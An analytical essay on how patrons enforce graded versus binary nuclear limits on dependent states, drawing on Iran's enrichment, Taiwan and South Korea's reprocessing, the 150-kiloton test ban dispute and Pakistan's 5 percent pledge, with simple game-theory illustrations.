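The United States and Israel openly held Iran to different standards. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) compares President Obama's red line, that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, with Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's, that it must not have the capability to make one. In practice many people took "capability" to mean one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium, but Netanyahu set his line earlier. At the United Nations in September 2012 he drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb, which Israeli officials explained stood for 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. With that much, Iran would be one or two months away from a significant quantity.

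The choice between these lines depended on predicting whether Iran would test a bomb before building an arsenal. If it did, the world would get a warning, and Obama could wait. If it followed Israel instead, it might turn its nuclear material into weapons without anyone noticing. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, said he did not know how anyone would verify that Iran had not assembled a bomb. Hymans and Gratias side with Obama because Iran had consistently tested its missiles before deploying them and, unlike Israel, had little to gain from an unannounced arsenal. They admit that this is a prediction, and a government that feared an Iranian bomb might not want to rely on it for its security.

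Obama's line was salient but hard to check. Netanyahu's was a number that inspectors could check, at least at the plants they visited, but 240 kilograms was not different in kind from 230. Iran appears to have treated the number as an amount it could stockpile up to. It kept enriching to 20 percent but converted some of the product into a form less convenient for further enrichment, so the stock counted against the line stayed below it.

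Levite and Dalton divide what people loosely call nuclear latency into stages. At one end, a country has a civil nuclear industry but no plan for a weapon, and is more than two years from a bomb. States further along deliberately keep the option open. A "threshold" state could produce a device within about three to six months of deciding to. States that have made the parts need weeks, and those that keep finished cores and explosives apart need hours or days. At the far end, states have assembled weapons on missiles or aircraft. These times are rough, and experts with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about them.

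The law does not settle when a state has crossed the line to having a bomb. The NPT forbids its non-nuclear members to "manufacture" nuclear weapons but does not define the word, and it allows them to withdraw at ninety days' notice. Inspectors also see only part of what a usable weapon requires. It takes fissile material, a warhead design, a delivery vehicle, trained forces to operate it and a plan for using it, but the IAEA's nonproliferation mandate covers only the material and the activities connected with it.

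A state can profit from its position on this scale without going further. While exploring a bomb in the 1950s, Sweden obtained civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of American protection. Levite and Dalton list several other benefits of staying at the threshold, including a bargaining chip, the freedom to put off the decision, and some deterrence. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann calls this last benefit latent nuclear deterrence, and in an interview with War on the Rocks (2026) he revisited his argument that a state can benefit from it without building weapons. A client that stops just short of the bomb may therefore comply with its patron's demand and still gain some of what the patron wanted to deny it.

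### Reprocessing plants in Taiwan and South Korea

The United States learned to make its demands earlier in a country's progress towards a bomb. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all had American security guarantees, yet *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017) finds that each went some way towards nuclear weapons. In the 1970s Washington concentrated on reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The NPT, which Taiwan ratified in 1970 and South Korea in 1975, allowed both to reprocess under inspection, but Washington told them not to.

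The United States had to repeat the demand to Taiwan several times. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* cites a US embassy cable of November 1973 reporting the foreign minister's assurance that Taiwan would not acquire a reprocessing plant, but Taiwanese scientists went on working on a small reprocessing laboratory. In September 1976 the government promised to give up all such activities, and in 1977 the United States made it dismantle the laboratory and shut down a research reactor for a time. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to the United States with evidence that the work had continued, and the United States had the reactor closed permanently. Levite and Dalton write that Taiwanese officials had been quite explicit that their aim early in the programme was to reach the threshold. A demand only that Taiwan not build a bomb would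 have allowed it to do so.

South Korea had agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In 1975 American officials pressed it to cancel, threatening to hold up financing for a nuclear power reactor and warning that the wider relationship was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase early in 1976. This demand was binary, whereas the limits the United States later set on South Korean missiles were graded.

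A plant is convenient to forbid because it is large and expensive and takes years to build. In the 1970s, a country like South Korea also had to buy one from a foreign company, whose government Washington could pressure too. The client either signs the contract or does not, so a demand to forgo the plant was still largely binary, although it drew the line further from the bomb itself. A plant is also worth less to the client than a bomb. In the earlier example, where the client would lose 100 if the patron withdrew, deterring a bomb worth 40 required a net chance of withdrawal above 40 percent. Deterring a plant worth 10 would require a net chance above only 10 percent, provided the patron would inflict the same loss over a plant.

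But the Taiwanese laboratory shows how this clarity can gradually be lost. Once a client has given up the large plant, the two sides argue about small plants, then about the size of a laboratory, then about which reactors the client may run. The patron then has to dispute ordinary research and energy policy, where the client has honest reasons to object.

The demand has also not stayed settled. Many South Korean politicians now openly call for nuclear latency. Poland's president has said that his country's security strategy should rest on "nuclear potential", and in June 2026 the Finnish parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law. Levite and Dalton link US allies' renewed interest to the fear that Washington will withdraw from its security arrangements. Lanoszka describes the same fear of abandonment, but the allies are responding by moving along the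 scale of latency, and none has announced a bomb.

### What Miller's study of sanctions measured

Nicholas Miller's 2014 study is the main statistical evidence that dependence on the United States restrains would-be proliferators. He wanted to explain why nearly a dozen states started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple have done so since, a change described in Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*. He analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled his own list of US nonproliferation sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He found that dependence deterred states mainly after Congress had made the threat of sanctions credible.

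In *Stopping the Bomb*, the 2018 book that grew out of this research, Miller measured dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and US troops in the country. He found that sanctions against programmes already under way succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), in a round table on the book, mostly accept his explanation for this low rate. One of the reviewers, Matthew Fuhrmann, compares the sanctions with traffic law, where the number of speeding tickets is a poor measure of whether the law works because the drivers it deters never get one.

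The reviewers were less sure how much of the change was due to American threats alone. The NPT came into force in 1970, only a few years before the new sanctions laws. Miller's result holds when he controls for membership in the treaty, but Fuhrmann points out that the treaty may have changed expectations even among countries outside it, and that its effects are hard to separate from those of the sanctions because the two periods overlap so much. Julia Macdonald adds that suppliers of nuclear technology began to restrict their exports at about the same time. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which was also working to stop proliferation. These objections don't change the direction of Miller's result, but they make the size of the American effect uncertain.

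The laws behind his threat applied before a country had a bomb. The Symington amendment of 1976 and the Glenn amendment of 1977 cut off most US aid, with some exceptions, to countries that traded in certain enrichment or reprocessing technology, and the Glenn amendment also covered nuclear explosions. The decline in new programmes therefore came in a period when a client could lose American support over an import. This is encouraging for efforts to limit activities short of the final danger. But importing a plant and exploding a device are both discrete events, so the study does not show that a threat would work equally well against a small increase in something that varies by degree.

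The study also has to treat starting a weapons programme as a yes-or-no event, and scholars disagree about which states started one. Two widely used datasets, by Philipp Bleek and Christopher Way, separate states that pursued a bomb from those that merely explored one. Bleek counts Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan as having explored a bomb, while Way counts them as having pursued one. For Yugoslavia their positions are reversed. Taiwan, one of Miller's two case studies, is bound to be hard to classify because its government aimed for the threshold. Jacob (2023), studying sanctions on Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, sorts restraint into slowing a programme, stopping it and rolling it back. Her categories suit the Taiwanese record better than a single yes or no, because the United States achieved some of each.

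### Iran at 60 percent

Iran's case shows where other states set the limit when the stakes are highest. It cannot show how well a patron's threats work on a client, because Iran did not depend on American protection while the United States was trying to stop its enrichment.

*The Puzzle of Nuclear Status* (2026) opens with President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad declaring Iran a "nuclear state" in February 2010 because its scientists had learned to enrich uranium to 20 percent. Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers lowered the level to 3.67 percent and capped the stock at 300 kilograms. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium at that level in June 2025. This contained some 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would have had to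 enrich it further to make the usual kind of weapon. No other state without nuclear weapons was enriching to that level.

Iran had not tested a bomb, and there was no public evidence that it had built one. US intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that they did not believe Iran was building one. Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had compared the programme to a car whose engine and gearbox Iran had made separately. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, considered enriching uranium to 60 percent enough to make Iran in essence a threshold nuclear weapon state.

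Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again. Levite and Dalton, writing in July 2026, counted Iran among the states that others had so far stopped from getting a nuclear weapon. The American strikes of 2025 are the clearest evidence here because they targeted only nuclear sites, whereas governments usually have several reasons for a longer war.

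These attacks did not follow the crossing of any one line. Iran had passed 5 percent, 20 percent and 60 percent enrichment without an open military attack on its enrichment plants, and it had been enriching to 60 percent for four years when the attacks came. By then its stock had grown, its defences had weakened and its opponents had become more willing to take the risk. They would have attacked many years earlier if their red line had been 20 percent enrichment, and would not yet have attacked if it had been a weapon.

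The bombing also made the programme harder to monitor. In the months after the June strikes, IAEA inspectors could not verify where the 60 percent enriched uranium was. Before the strikes, they could measure the graded quantity with some accuracy, though they could not see whether anyone was designing a warhead.

Iran's large stock of uranium worried Israel and the United States but did not deter them from attacking. Levite and Dalton think Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of the bomb left them open to attack, especially when they compare themselves with North Korea. If that conclusion is right, most of the protection comes from having the bomb rather than from latency.

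### Which properties the bomb had

Of the four properties that make a target binary, the bomb most clearly had a step in strategic value. The ability to build a weapon (latency) gives a state influence, but a working weapon gives it much more, as the contrast between Iran and North Korea suggests. A state's progress toward the bomb moved in steps only at the end, when it assembled whole weapons. Before that, progress was gradual and measured in kilograms of fissile material, percent enrichment and the months needed to build a weapon.

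The path to the bomb also had salient points, but there were several, and governments had made some of them salient. A nuclear test stands out by its nature, while a reprocessing plant stood out in the 1970s because Washington, and later Congress, decided to treat it as a warning sign, although the NPT allowed it. Observability was uneven. Outsiders could see tests and large plants, and could measure uranium where inspectors had access, but they could easily miss the step from material to weapon, which is the step "no bomb" refers to.

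The United States therefore seldom had a target that was binary in every respect. It instead enforced limits on specific steps it could observe, such as a test, a purchase or a plant, and accepted that a country could get around each limit. With South Korea in 1976, such a limit was enough. With Taiwan, it took three attempts over fifteen years. Israel, South Africa and Pakistan kept to the visible limits for a time while they built weapons.

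## Why a severe threat can fail against small breaches

When Washington threatened its relationship with South Korea over a reprocessing plant, the issue was one large purchase that Seoul would either make or cancel. If a client exceeds a numerical limit by 3 percent, its patron has a worse choice between punishing it far out of proportion to the breach and letting the breach pass, perhaps to face another. Schelling compared the problem to telling a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts its feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon its parents are shouting at it to stay where they can see it.

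A state using what writers on strategy call salami tactics makes a small change without asking, such as moving a fence or widening a patrol, and keeps it too minor to provoke serious retaliation. Its rival must then accept the change or start a confrontation to reverse it. If the rival accepts, the state can try again. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the name to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who said in the late 1940s that he had beaten his rivals by getting them to cut away their own party slice by slice.

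The argument that dependence-based threats lose force against graded targets rests on four premises:

1. The penalty is large, and carrying it out hurts the patron as well as the client.
2. No small breach does enough harm to justify that penalty.
3. Small breaches are hard to prove.
4. A limit that could sit anywhere on a scale can also move, so the client doubts that compliance will end the demands.

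A patron hesitates to carry out a threat when the penalty would hurt its own interests and the breach is small. Either poor evidence or weak assurances can undermine a threat even if the patron is willing to carry it out.

### Penalties that hurt the patron

A patron loses a lot by withdrawing protection from an ally, as Lanoszka argued. But this makes small breaches hard to punish only if the patron has no other penalty, and patrons often have others that would harm them less.

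Schelling gives an example from June 1945, when French troops under Charles de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy. France wanted to annex the valley as a minor change to the frontier, and the French announced that they would treat any attempt to remove the troops as hostile. Fighting an ally would have badly damaged Allied unity, so President Truman instead told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left. The army depended completely on those supplies, and the threat worked. Schelling thought such pressure was safe to use because a cut in supplies does little harm on the first day and only slightly more on the second, so the other side never faces a sudden attack that it feels bound to resist.

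Truman threatened to cut off supplies that an ally depended on, and his demand was modest. The threat succeeded because he could stop the supplies without ending the alliance. Maass similarly advises governments facing salami tactics today to prepare a range of lesser punishments, including non-military ones, because he thinks threats of a major war over a minor interest are hard to believe.

A milder punishment is a more credible threat, but the target can also endure it more easily. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions. The Russian prime minister estimated that these had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Russia kept Crimea. Maass thinks President Putin probably expected a lighter punishment and went ahead because he wanted to keep Ukraine out of NATO, secure the naval base at Sevastopol and win support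 at home. Russia did not depend on the West as the French army had depended on American supplies, so the case is better evidence about the size of the penalty than about dependence.

### Ten small steps

This example uses invented numbers to show when a small breach is worth punishing. Suppose that a full breach would harm the patron by 100, and that withdrawing its support would stop the breach but harm the patron by 60. If the client commits the whole breach at once, the patron is better off withdrawing support, because it loses 60 instead of 100.

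Now suppose the client divides the breach into ten steps, each of which harms the patron by 10. The patron would lose 60 by punishing any one step, and would prevent a loss of only 10. A patron that judges each step by itself therefore never enforces the limit, and it loses the full 100, even though it would have accepted a loss of 60 to prevent a single breach of that size.

A more far-sighted patron asks what the first step says about the rest. Let f be the chance that the client will take all nine remaining steps unless someone stops it. The patron should then enforce at the first step if

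10 + 90f ≥ 60

which means that f must be at least 0.56. So the patron needs to think it slightly more likely than not that the client means to go all the way.

Maass's model has a more general version of this condition, in which a state accepts a fait accompli if it would lose more than v × (i + x) by retaliating. The state has just lost i and expects to lose x later, and v is the chance that retaliation reverses the change. The example above assumes that retaliation always works. If it works 80 percent of the time, f has to reach 0.72. If it works less than 60 percent of the time, the patron should not retaliate even if the other nine steps are certain to come.

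Reputation, however, can give a patron a reason to enforce, since a patron with many clients may punish one of them to warn the rest. If the patron values that warning at 20, it should enforce once f reaches 0.33.

A patron has more reason to expect further breaches when a client crosses a salient line than when it slightly exceeds a numerical limit, since a small excess could be an accident or a difference in bookkeeping.

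States that use salami tactics try to keep f low by looking harmless. Maass's main historical case is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. President Madison sent agents to encourage local revolts, disowned the agents when other governments complained, and annexed the districts around Baton Rouge in 1810 and Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized most of the remaining Spanish forts, and President Monroe said Jackson had exceeded his orders. Spain ceded Florida in 1819 in return for a firm border between the United States and Spanish Mexico. Six years later the United States was asking newly independent Mexico to move that border. However, Spain was probably too weak to fight regardless of what it believed about American intentions, so the reassurances may not have made much difference.

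A patron may become suspicious after a few steps and act, but the longer it waits, the less it can save. If it cannot undo the steps already taken, then by the fifth step it can prevent a loss of only 60, and by the sixth a loss of only 50, which is less than the cost of enforcement.

The table follows a patron that initially sees a 15 percent chance that its client is determined to take all ten steps. The patron believes that a client without such a plan has a 50 percent chance of taking each step anyway. After each step the client takes, the patron uses Bayes' rule to raise its estimate that the client is determined to take all ten.

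| Step | Loss the patron can still prevent | Suspicion that would justify enforcement | Suspicion the patron has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 56% | 26% |
| 2 | 90 | 63% | 41% |
| 3 | 80 | 71% | 59% |
| 4 | 70 | 83% | 74% |
| 5 | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| 6 | 50 | Enforcement no longer pays | 92% |

The patron's suspicion rises at every step but never reaches the level that would justify acting. By the time the patron is almost sure of the client's plan, it has too little left to protect. A more distrustful patron would do better. If its suspicion started at 25 percent instead of 15, it would have reason to act by the third step.

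The result also depends on whether the patron can reverse what the client has done. If withdrawing support made the client give up everything it had gained, the patron could recover 60 at the sixth step and would act then even without looking ahead. But the client may not be able to give up everything. It can ship its enriched uranium abroad, for example, while its engineers still know how to make more.

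### How often states take territory in slices

Altman found that states have rarely used small breaches to take land from their neighbours, which suggests that such breaches are not usually safe. In his data on territorial gains since 1918, only a few cases look like one state repeatedly taking small pieces of land from another in peacetime. They include Germany in the 1930s, India and China around 1960, Vietnam and Cambodia in the late 1970s, and the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where several states have advanced over decades.

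Single slices are much more common. Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and tried to occupy large areas. Since then, they have more often seized a small region and tried to avoid war. Maass cites Altman's earlier finding that, since the First World War, states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by fait accompli as by threat.

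Many states take a first slice, but few come back for a second. Some probably wanted only one, so a patron would be wrong to treat every small breach as the start of a campaign. Others met more resistance than they expected. Altman finds that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945, so a patron would also be wrong to assume that nobody punishes small breaches. Both explanations count against the idea that a determined state can usually get whatever it wants one slice at a time.

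There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this evidence. First, Maass treats salami tactics as a policy, so a planned campaign that fails after the first slice still counts, but a list of repeated gains would omit it. Second, land is unusual because a border is salient and people living beside it will notice foreign troops within hours. A client that exceeds a quantity limit inside its own territory crosses no such line, and there may be no witnesses.

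### Heavy and proportionate penalties

The example so far covers only the patron, but a small breach matters little to the client too. If the client gains little from each step, even a slight risk of a very large loss should deter it.

Suppose each step is worth 12 to the client, the patron's support is worth 200 to it, and the patron is certain to withdraw all its support whenever it detects a step. Because 6 percent of 200 is 12, the client is better off complying as long as the chance of detection is above 6 percent, which even poor inspectors could achieve.

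But the patron in the example is reluctant to withdraw over one step, and the client may know it. If the client thinks the patron would carry out its threat only one time in ten, the chance of detection has to exceed 60 percent to deter it. If the client thinks the patron would follow through less than 6 percent of the time, even certain detection will not deter it.

Schelling suggested that a state whose commitments are vague at the edges can deter small breaches through a reputation for occasionally overreacting, much as a few hidden traps can protect a field that has no fence. In the example, a patron that detected every step and punished one in ten at random would impose an average loss of 20, which is enough to deter a gain of 12. Schelling pointed to Cuba, where the Soviet Union advanced by small steps for a long time until the United States reacted. But a patron that punishes unpredictably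 also worries clients that comply.

The patron could instead make the penalty fit the breach. Suppose it withdraws support worth 20 to the client and loses 6 by doing so, a tenth of what it would lose from complete withdrawal. It is now willing to punish a single step, because losing 6 prevents a loss of 10. The threat is now credible, but the smaller penalty deters only if the patron detects more than 60 percent of steps, a much higher share than complete withdrawal would require.

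The patron can also choose a penalty between these extremes. If punishing harms the patron in proportion to the penalty, it would be willing to impose a loss of up to about 33 over one step, which deters if it detects at least 36 percent of steps. A middle-sized penalty works less well if each punishment also does the patron a fixed amount of harm, such as by causing a public quarrel. If that fixed harm is 5, the heaviest penalty worth imposing falls to about 17, and the patron has to detect at least 72 percent of steps to deter them.

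### When the patron's estimates are wrong

In these percentages, a breach is either detected or not. But a patron that monitors a quantity usually gets an estimate, which may be wrong even if the client is hiding nothing.

Suppose the errors in a patron's estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of two on a logarithmic scale, so that about two-thirds of the estimates fall between half and twice the true value. If a client is exactly at the limit, half of the estimates will be above it. A patron that accused the client whenever an estimate exceeded the limit would therefore accuse it wrongly half the time.

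To keep false accusations below 5 percent, the patron should accuse only if the estimate is more than 3.1 times the limit. (The upper 5 percent of a normal distribution begins 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 2 to the power of 1.645 is about 3.1.) Under this rule, the patron would accuse a client at twice the limit only 26 percent of the time. It would have a 95 percent chance of catching a client only if the client were at almost ten times the limit.

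A client that exceeds the limit by 10 percent runs hardly more risk than one that obeys. The patron would accuse it in fewer than 7 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for a client exactly at the limit. In the earlier inequality, (p − q) × L > V, these figures are p, the chance of punishment after a breach, and q, the chance of punishment despite compliance. They differ by about 1.6 percentage points. Multiplied by a loss (L) of 200, that difference gives only about 3, far less than the 12 (V) that the client gains from the breach.

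Measurement error can therefore keep even a severe penalty from deterring a breach, even if the patron is certain to impose it. If the breach is still worth 12, a loss of 200 begins to deter once the client is about a third over the limit, while a proportionate loss of 20 does not deter until the client reaches about four times the limit. Measurement error also hurts an honest client, which has to stay well below the limit to avoid a false accusation. At half the limit, that risk falls to 0.4 percent, but the client gives up half of what the agreement allowed.

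Better measurement would narrow this gap. By averaging four independent estimates of the same quantity, the patron could accuse at 1.8 times the limit instead of 3.1. Averaging does not help if all the estimates share the same mistake, as US estimates of Soviet nuclear tests did.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The 150-kiloton cap in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 was a graded target from the start. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how the Americans chose it. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Overnight, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that the defence secretary would accept nothing below 150, and he raised the American offer before the Soviets had replied. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could monitor any of the three limits, and the Americans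 probably settled on 150 because it interfered least with their weapons programme.

The United States estimated the yields of Soviet tests by measuring their seismic waves at distant stations. It converted the size of the waves into kilotons with a formula based mainly on its own tests in Nevada. But the rock beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much more of the wave than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looked larger than the same explosion in Nevada. American scientists had known this since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also absorbs little, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

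When both sides began observing the limit in 1976, US Air Force analysts reported several Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviets rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for geology, but to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, they recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. Explosions near the limit still looked like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

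Critics of the Soviet Union thought the correction was the mistake. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a 1984 paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the Carter administration had adjusted its calculations to avoid confronting Moscow. Under the adjusted calculations, tests that had appeared to be about 300 kilotons fell within the legal limit, but within a year the Soviets again seemed to be exceeding it by a factor of two.

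Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that the false charges arose because geology had not been properly allowed for. Their argument is stronger, because the Alaskan explosion had shown the size of the error years before anyone had a reason to excuse Soviet tests. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, also examined Soviet compliance in a 1988 report. Van der Vink and Paine write that, with the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but all were within the scatter expected from tests at or below the limit.

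American officials described their measurements as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of the estimates would fall between half and twice the true yield. On a logarithmic scale, this error was only about half as large as in the example above. Even so, a government that wanted to keep false accusations below 5 percent could have accused the Soviets only over readings above about 265 kilotons. The shared error from geology added to this uncertainty.

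Some officials used the uncertainty to argue against the treaty. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton explosion would have less than one chance in 40 of producing a reading that low, and about the same chance of appearing to exceed 600. A government planning to cheat could not count on the error making its test look smaller. This is a good objection to the premise about proof, because a client may fear detection even if its patron could not prove a violation. The objection is strongest if the penalty is heavy, since a heavy penalty deters even when the risk of detection is low.

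President Reagan wanted a more direct method, in which inspectors lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the explosion and timed the shock wave as it crushed the cable. His administration said this would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3. By the earlier calculation, that would have allowed an accusation at about 185 kilotons. In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the method used on an American test, and according to the *Washington Post* it gave readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department announced that the test had complied with the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that Soviet seismic stations, which the Americans considered unreliable, had put the yield at 140 kilotons, within the limit.

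Because nobody can predict the yield of a new weapon exactly, the treaty's negotiators allowed each side one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, in what officials called the "whoops" clause. Such a clause protects an honest state from punishment for an accident. It also means a reading of 160 kilotons has two innocent explanations, a measuring error or a permitted slip, and the patron would have to rule out both before it could justify a penalty.

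The treaty also required the two sides to exchange the geological data and known yields that would have corrected the formula, but only after ratification. Several US senators opposed ratification because they doubted the measurements. The exchange did not take place until June 1988, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Arms Control Association.

Van der Vink and Paine, who were sympathetic to a complete test ban, believe that its opponents in the US government prolonged the argument on purpose. The agencies that judged whether the treaty could work often wanted to keep testing. If this is right, better instruments alone would not have settled the argument. A government can use an uncertain measurement to excuse a partner it wants to keep, or to accuse one it already distrusts.

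The dispute shows how long two governments can argue over a graded limit. For most of a decade, Washington accused Moscow of exceeding the limit but continued to observe it itself. The dispute does not show how a client would have responded to a threat, because the Soviet Union was a rival that did not depend on the United States.

### Limits that can move

In 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that Soviet violations were likely because the United States could not verify compliance beyond a reasonable doubt. By that reasoning, a state could obey the limit and still be judged in violation. A client judged this way would have little faith in its patron's assurance that it won't be punished if it complies, and it may also suspect that the limit will change.

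Schelling explained the difficulty by distinguishing threats that deter from threats that compel. "Do nothing" is a simple demand, but "go back" leaves open how far. A state that retreats a mile under pressure wants assurance that its opponent will not demand a second, and Schelling thought this was hard to prove in advance without a long record of keeping one's word. A graded limit raises the same problem whenever the patron can tighten it, because a client that accepts a ceiling of 100 could be told to accept 90 next year.

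The client then has the patron's problem in reverse. Suppose that the client loses 12 each time the limit is tightened, that nine more tightenings may follow the first, and that it expects to lose 60 on average if it defies its patron. Judged separately, each demand is worth accepting. But if the client thinks all nine further demands will follow with probability g, accepting the first means an expected loss of 12 + 108g, which is more than 60 once g passes 0.44. It would then do better to refuse the first demand, since each later one will look just as minor when it arrives.

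Opponents of the test limit in Washington reasoned similarly. According to van der Vink and Paine, they saw ratifying the 150-kiloton treaty as the first step towards a complete test ban. They could easily have accepted that cap, but they opposed it because lower caps might follow.

Binary targets also have this problem, as the successive American demands on Taiwan showed. A limit of zero cannot be lowered, but the ban can be extended to neighbouring activities, and a client that has given up one activity may reasonably wonder which will be next.

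A numerical limit can also stay fixed for years. Kissinger raised the threshold for nuclear tests to 150 kilotons overnight, but it was still 150 when the treaty Nixon and Brezhnev had signed entered into force sixteen years later. The treaty contained that figure, and neither government could change it without the other's consent. A patron that wants a believable assurance could bind itself similarly by fixing the limit for a set number of years and giving the client a say in any revision. The drawback is that if the dangerous level turned out to be lower than the patron had thought, it would already have promised not to ask for more restraint.

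## Two graded limits on dependent partners: Pakistan and South Korea

Unlike the Soviet Union, Pakistan and South Korea needed American help. In the mid-1980s Pakistan received about $600 million a year in US military and economic aid, and South Korea relied on US troops and a defence treaty. Washington asked Pakistan not to enrich uranium above 5 percent and South Korea not to build ballistic missiles with a range of more than 180 kilometres. Pakistan broke its limit within two years but kept its aid until 1990. South Korea appears to have stayed within its limit for four decades, while persuading Washington to raise it several times and finally to abolish it.

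### The letter on 5 percent

In 1979 the Carter administration discovered Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and suspended aid under the Symington amendment. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the United States' supply route to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The Reagan administration then persuaded Congress to waive the Symington amendment for five years, on condition that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a bomb.

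In December 1982 President Reagan gave Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, a longer list. Pakistan was not to assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards (the rules under which the IAEA inspects nuclear material) or reprocess spent fuel outside those safeguards. In a note of May 1984 the United States added that it would be obliged to end its security assistance if Pakistan did any of these things. The list covered only acts and did not limit what the plant at Kahuta could produce.

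By the summer of 1984, US intelligence expected the Kahuta enrichment plant to give Pakistan enough material to stockpile weapons. Zia told the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 percent, and Washington wanted this in writing. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, uses declassified papers to follow the argument over what to threaten if Zia broke his word. The Pentagon preferred a draft saying that a breach would have "the gravest impact". The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency preferred one saying that the United States would terminate its security assistance. Drafts between these two included a warning that a breach would make the aid impossible to sustain. Officials saw a "stark choice" between accepting Pakistan's nuclear activities and ending the security relationship, and they thought either would be a serious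 defeat.

Kenneth Adelman, ACDA's director, wrote to Reagan on 4 September that the State Department's draft letter was too vague. He wanted to keep the aid programme but expected Congress to end it if Pakistan began in effect to stockpile weapons. He feared the letter would lead Zia to underestimate that risk and go ahead when an accurate estimate might have stopped him.

Reagan's letter of 12 September thanked Zia for the assurance on 5 percent. It said that enrichment above that level would have the same significance as the acts the two men had discussed in 1982, such as unsafeguarded reprocessing, and "the same implications for our security program and relationship". It did not say that aid would end. Zia could have inferred that it would by comparing the letter with the note of May 1984, which listed unsafeguarded reprocessing among the acts that would end aid. But the talking points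 drafted for Hinton mentioned no penalty and assured Zia that Washington was fully committed to supporting him. By late 1987 an ACDA official was listing enrichment with the earlier red lines, which makes the letter sound more explicit than it was.

Zia replied on 7 November, in a letter congratulating Reagan on his re-election. He wrote that Pakistan had no intention of making or exploding a nuclear device and that its enrichment was for research and fuel. He did not mention the 5 percent limit Washington had asked for, which inspectors could have checked, unlike a statement of intent. He added that India had rejected his proposals for mutual inspections and that he had some misgivings about "the value of unilateral gestures".

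Some American officials also got the figure wrong. A White House staff paper that November called the limit 3 percent. Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, thought the United States was in good shape with the 3 percent commitment, and John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser, tried to persuade him otherwise. The error made little practical difference, since uranium at either level is reactor fuel. But it suggests that the limit was not very salient, because nobody would have misremembered a ban on nuclear tests.

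Officials at the State and Defense departments considered sending a tough reply and delaying a sale of Sidewinder air defence missiles. In March 1985 the administration notified Congress that it would supply 500 of the missiles. Burr concludes that the administration had decided not to use aid as leverage.

### The broken pledge

Adelman returned to the subject in a memorandum to the White House on 16 June 1986. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986) stated that Pakistan had broken the pledge and had produced enough highly enriched uranium for one or more nuclear devices. American officials had confronted Zia with the evidence in April, but he denied it and production continued. Adelman complained that the United States had done nothing but "jawbone", and warned that more talk without action would convince Zia that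 he could lie with impunity.

Adelman proposed that Reagan halt all action on military sales to Pakistan while the government reviewed its policy, with a deadline of 30 September. He predicted that Zia would give way if the warning had some force. But he acknowledged in the memorandum that the threat was weak, because he assumed the United States would not want to end the aid and damage its interests in Afghanistan. If Zia refused to give way, Washington might have to back down and lose credibility, or accept Pakistani enrichment as the least bad outcome.

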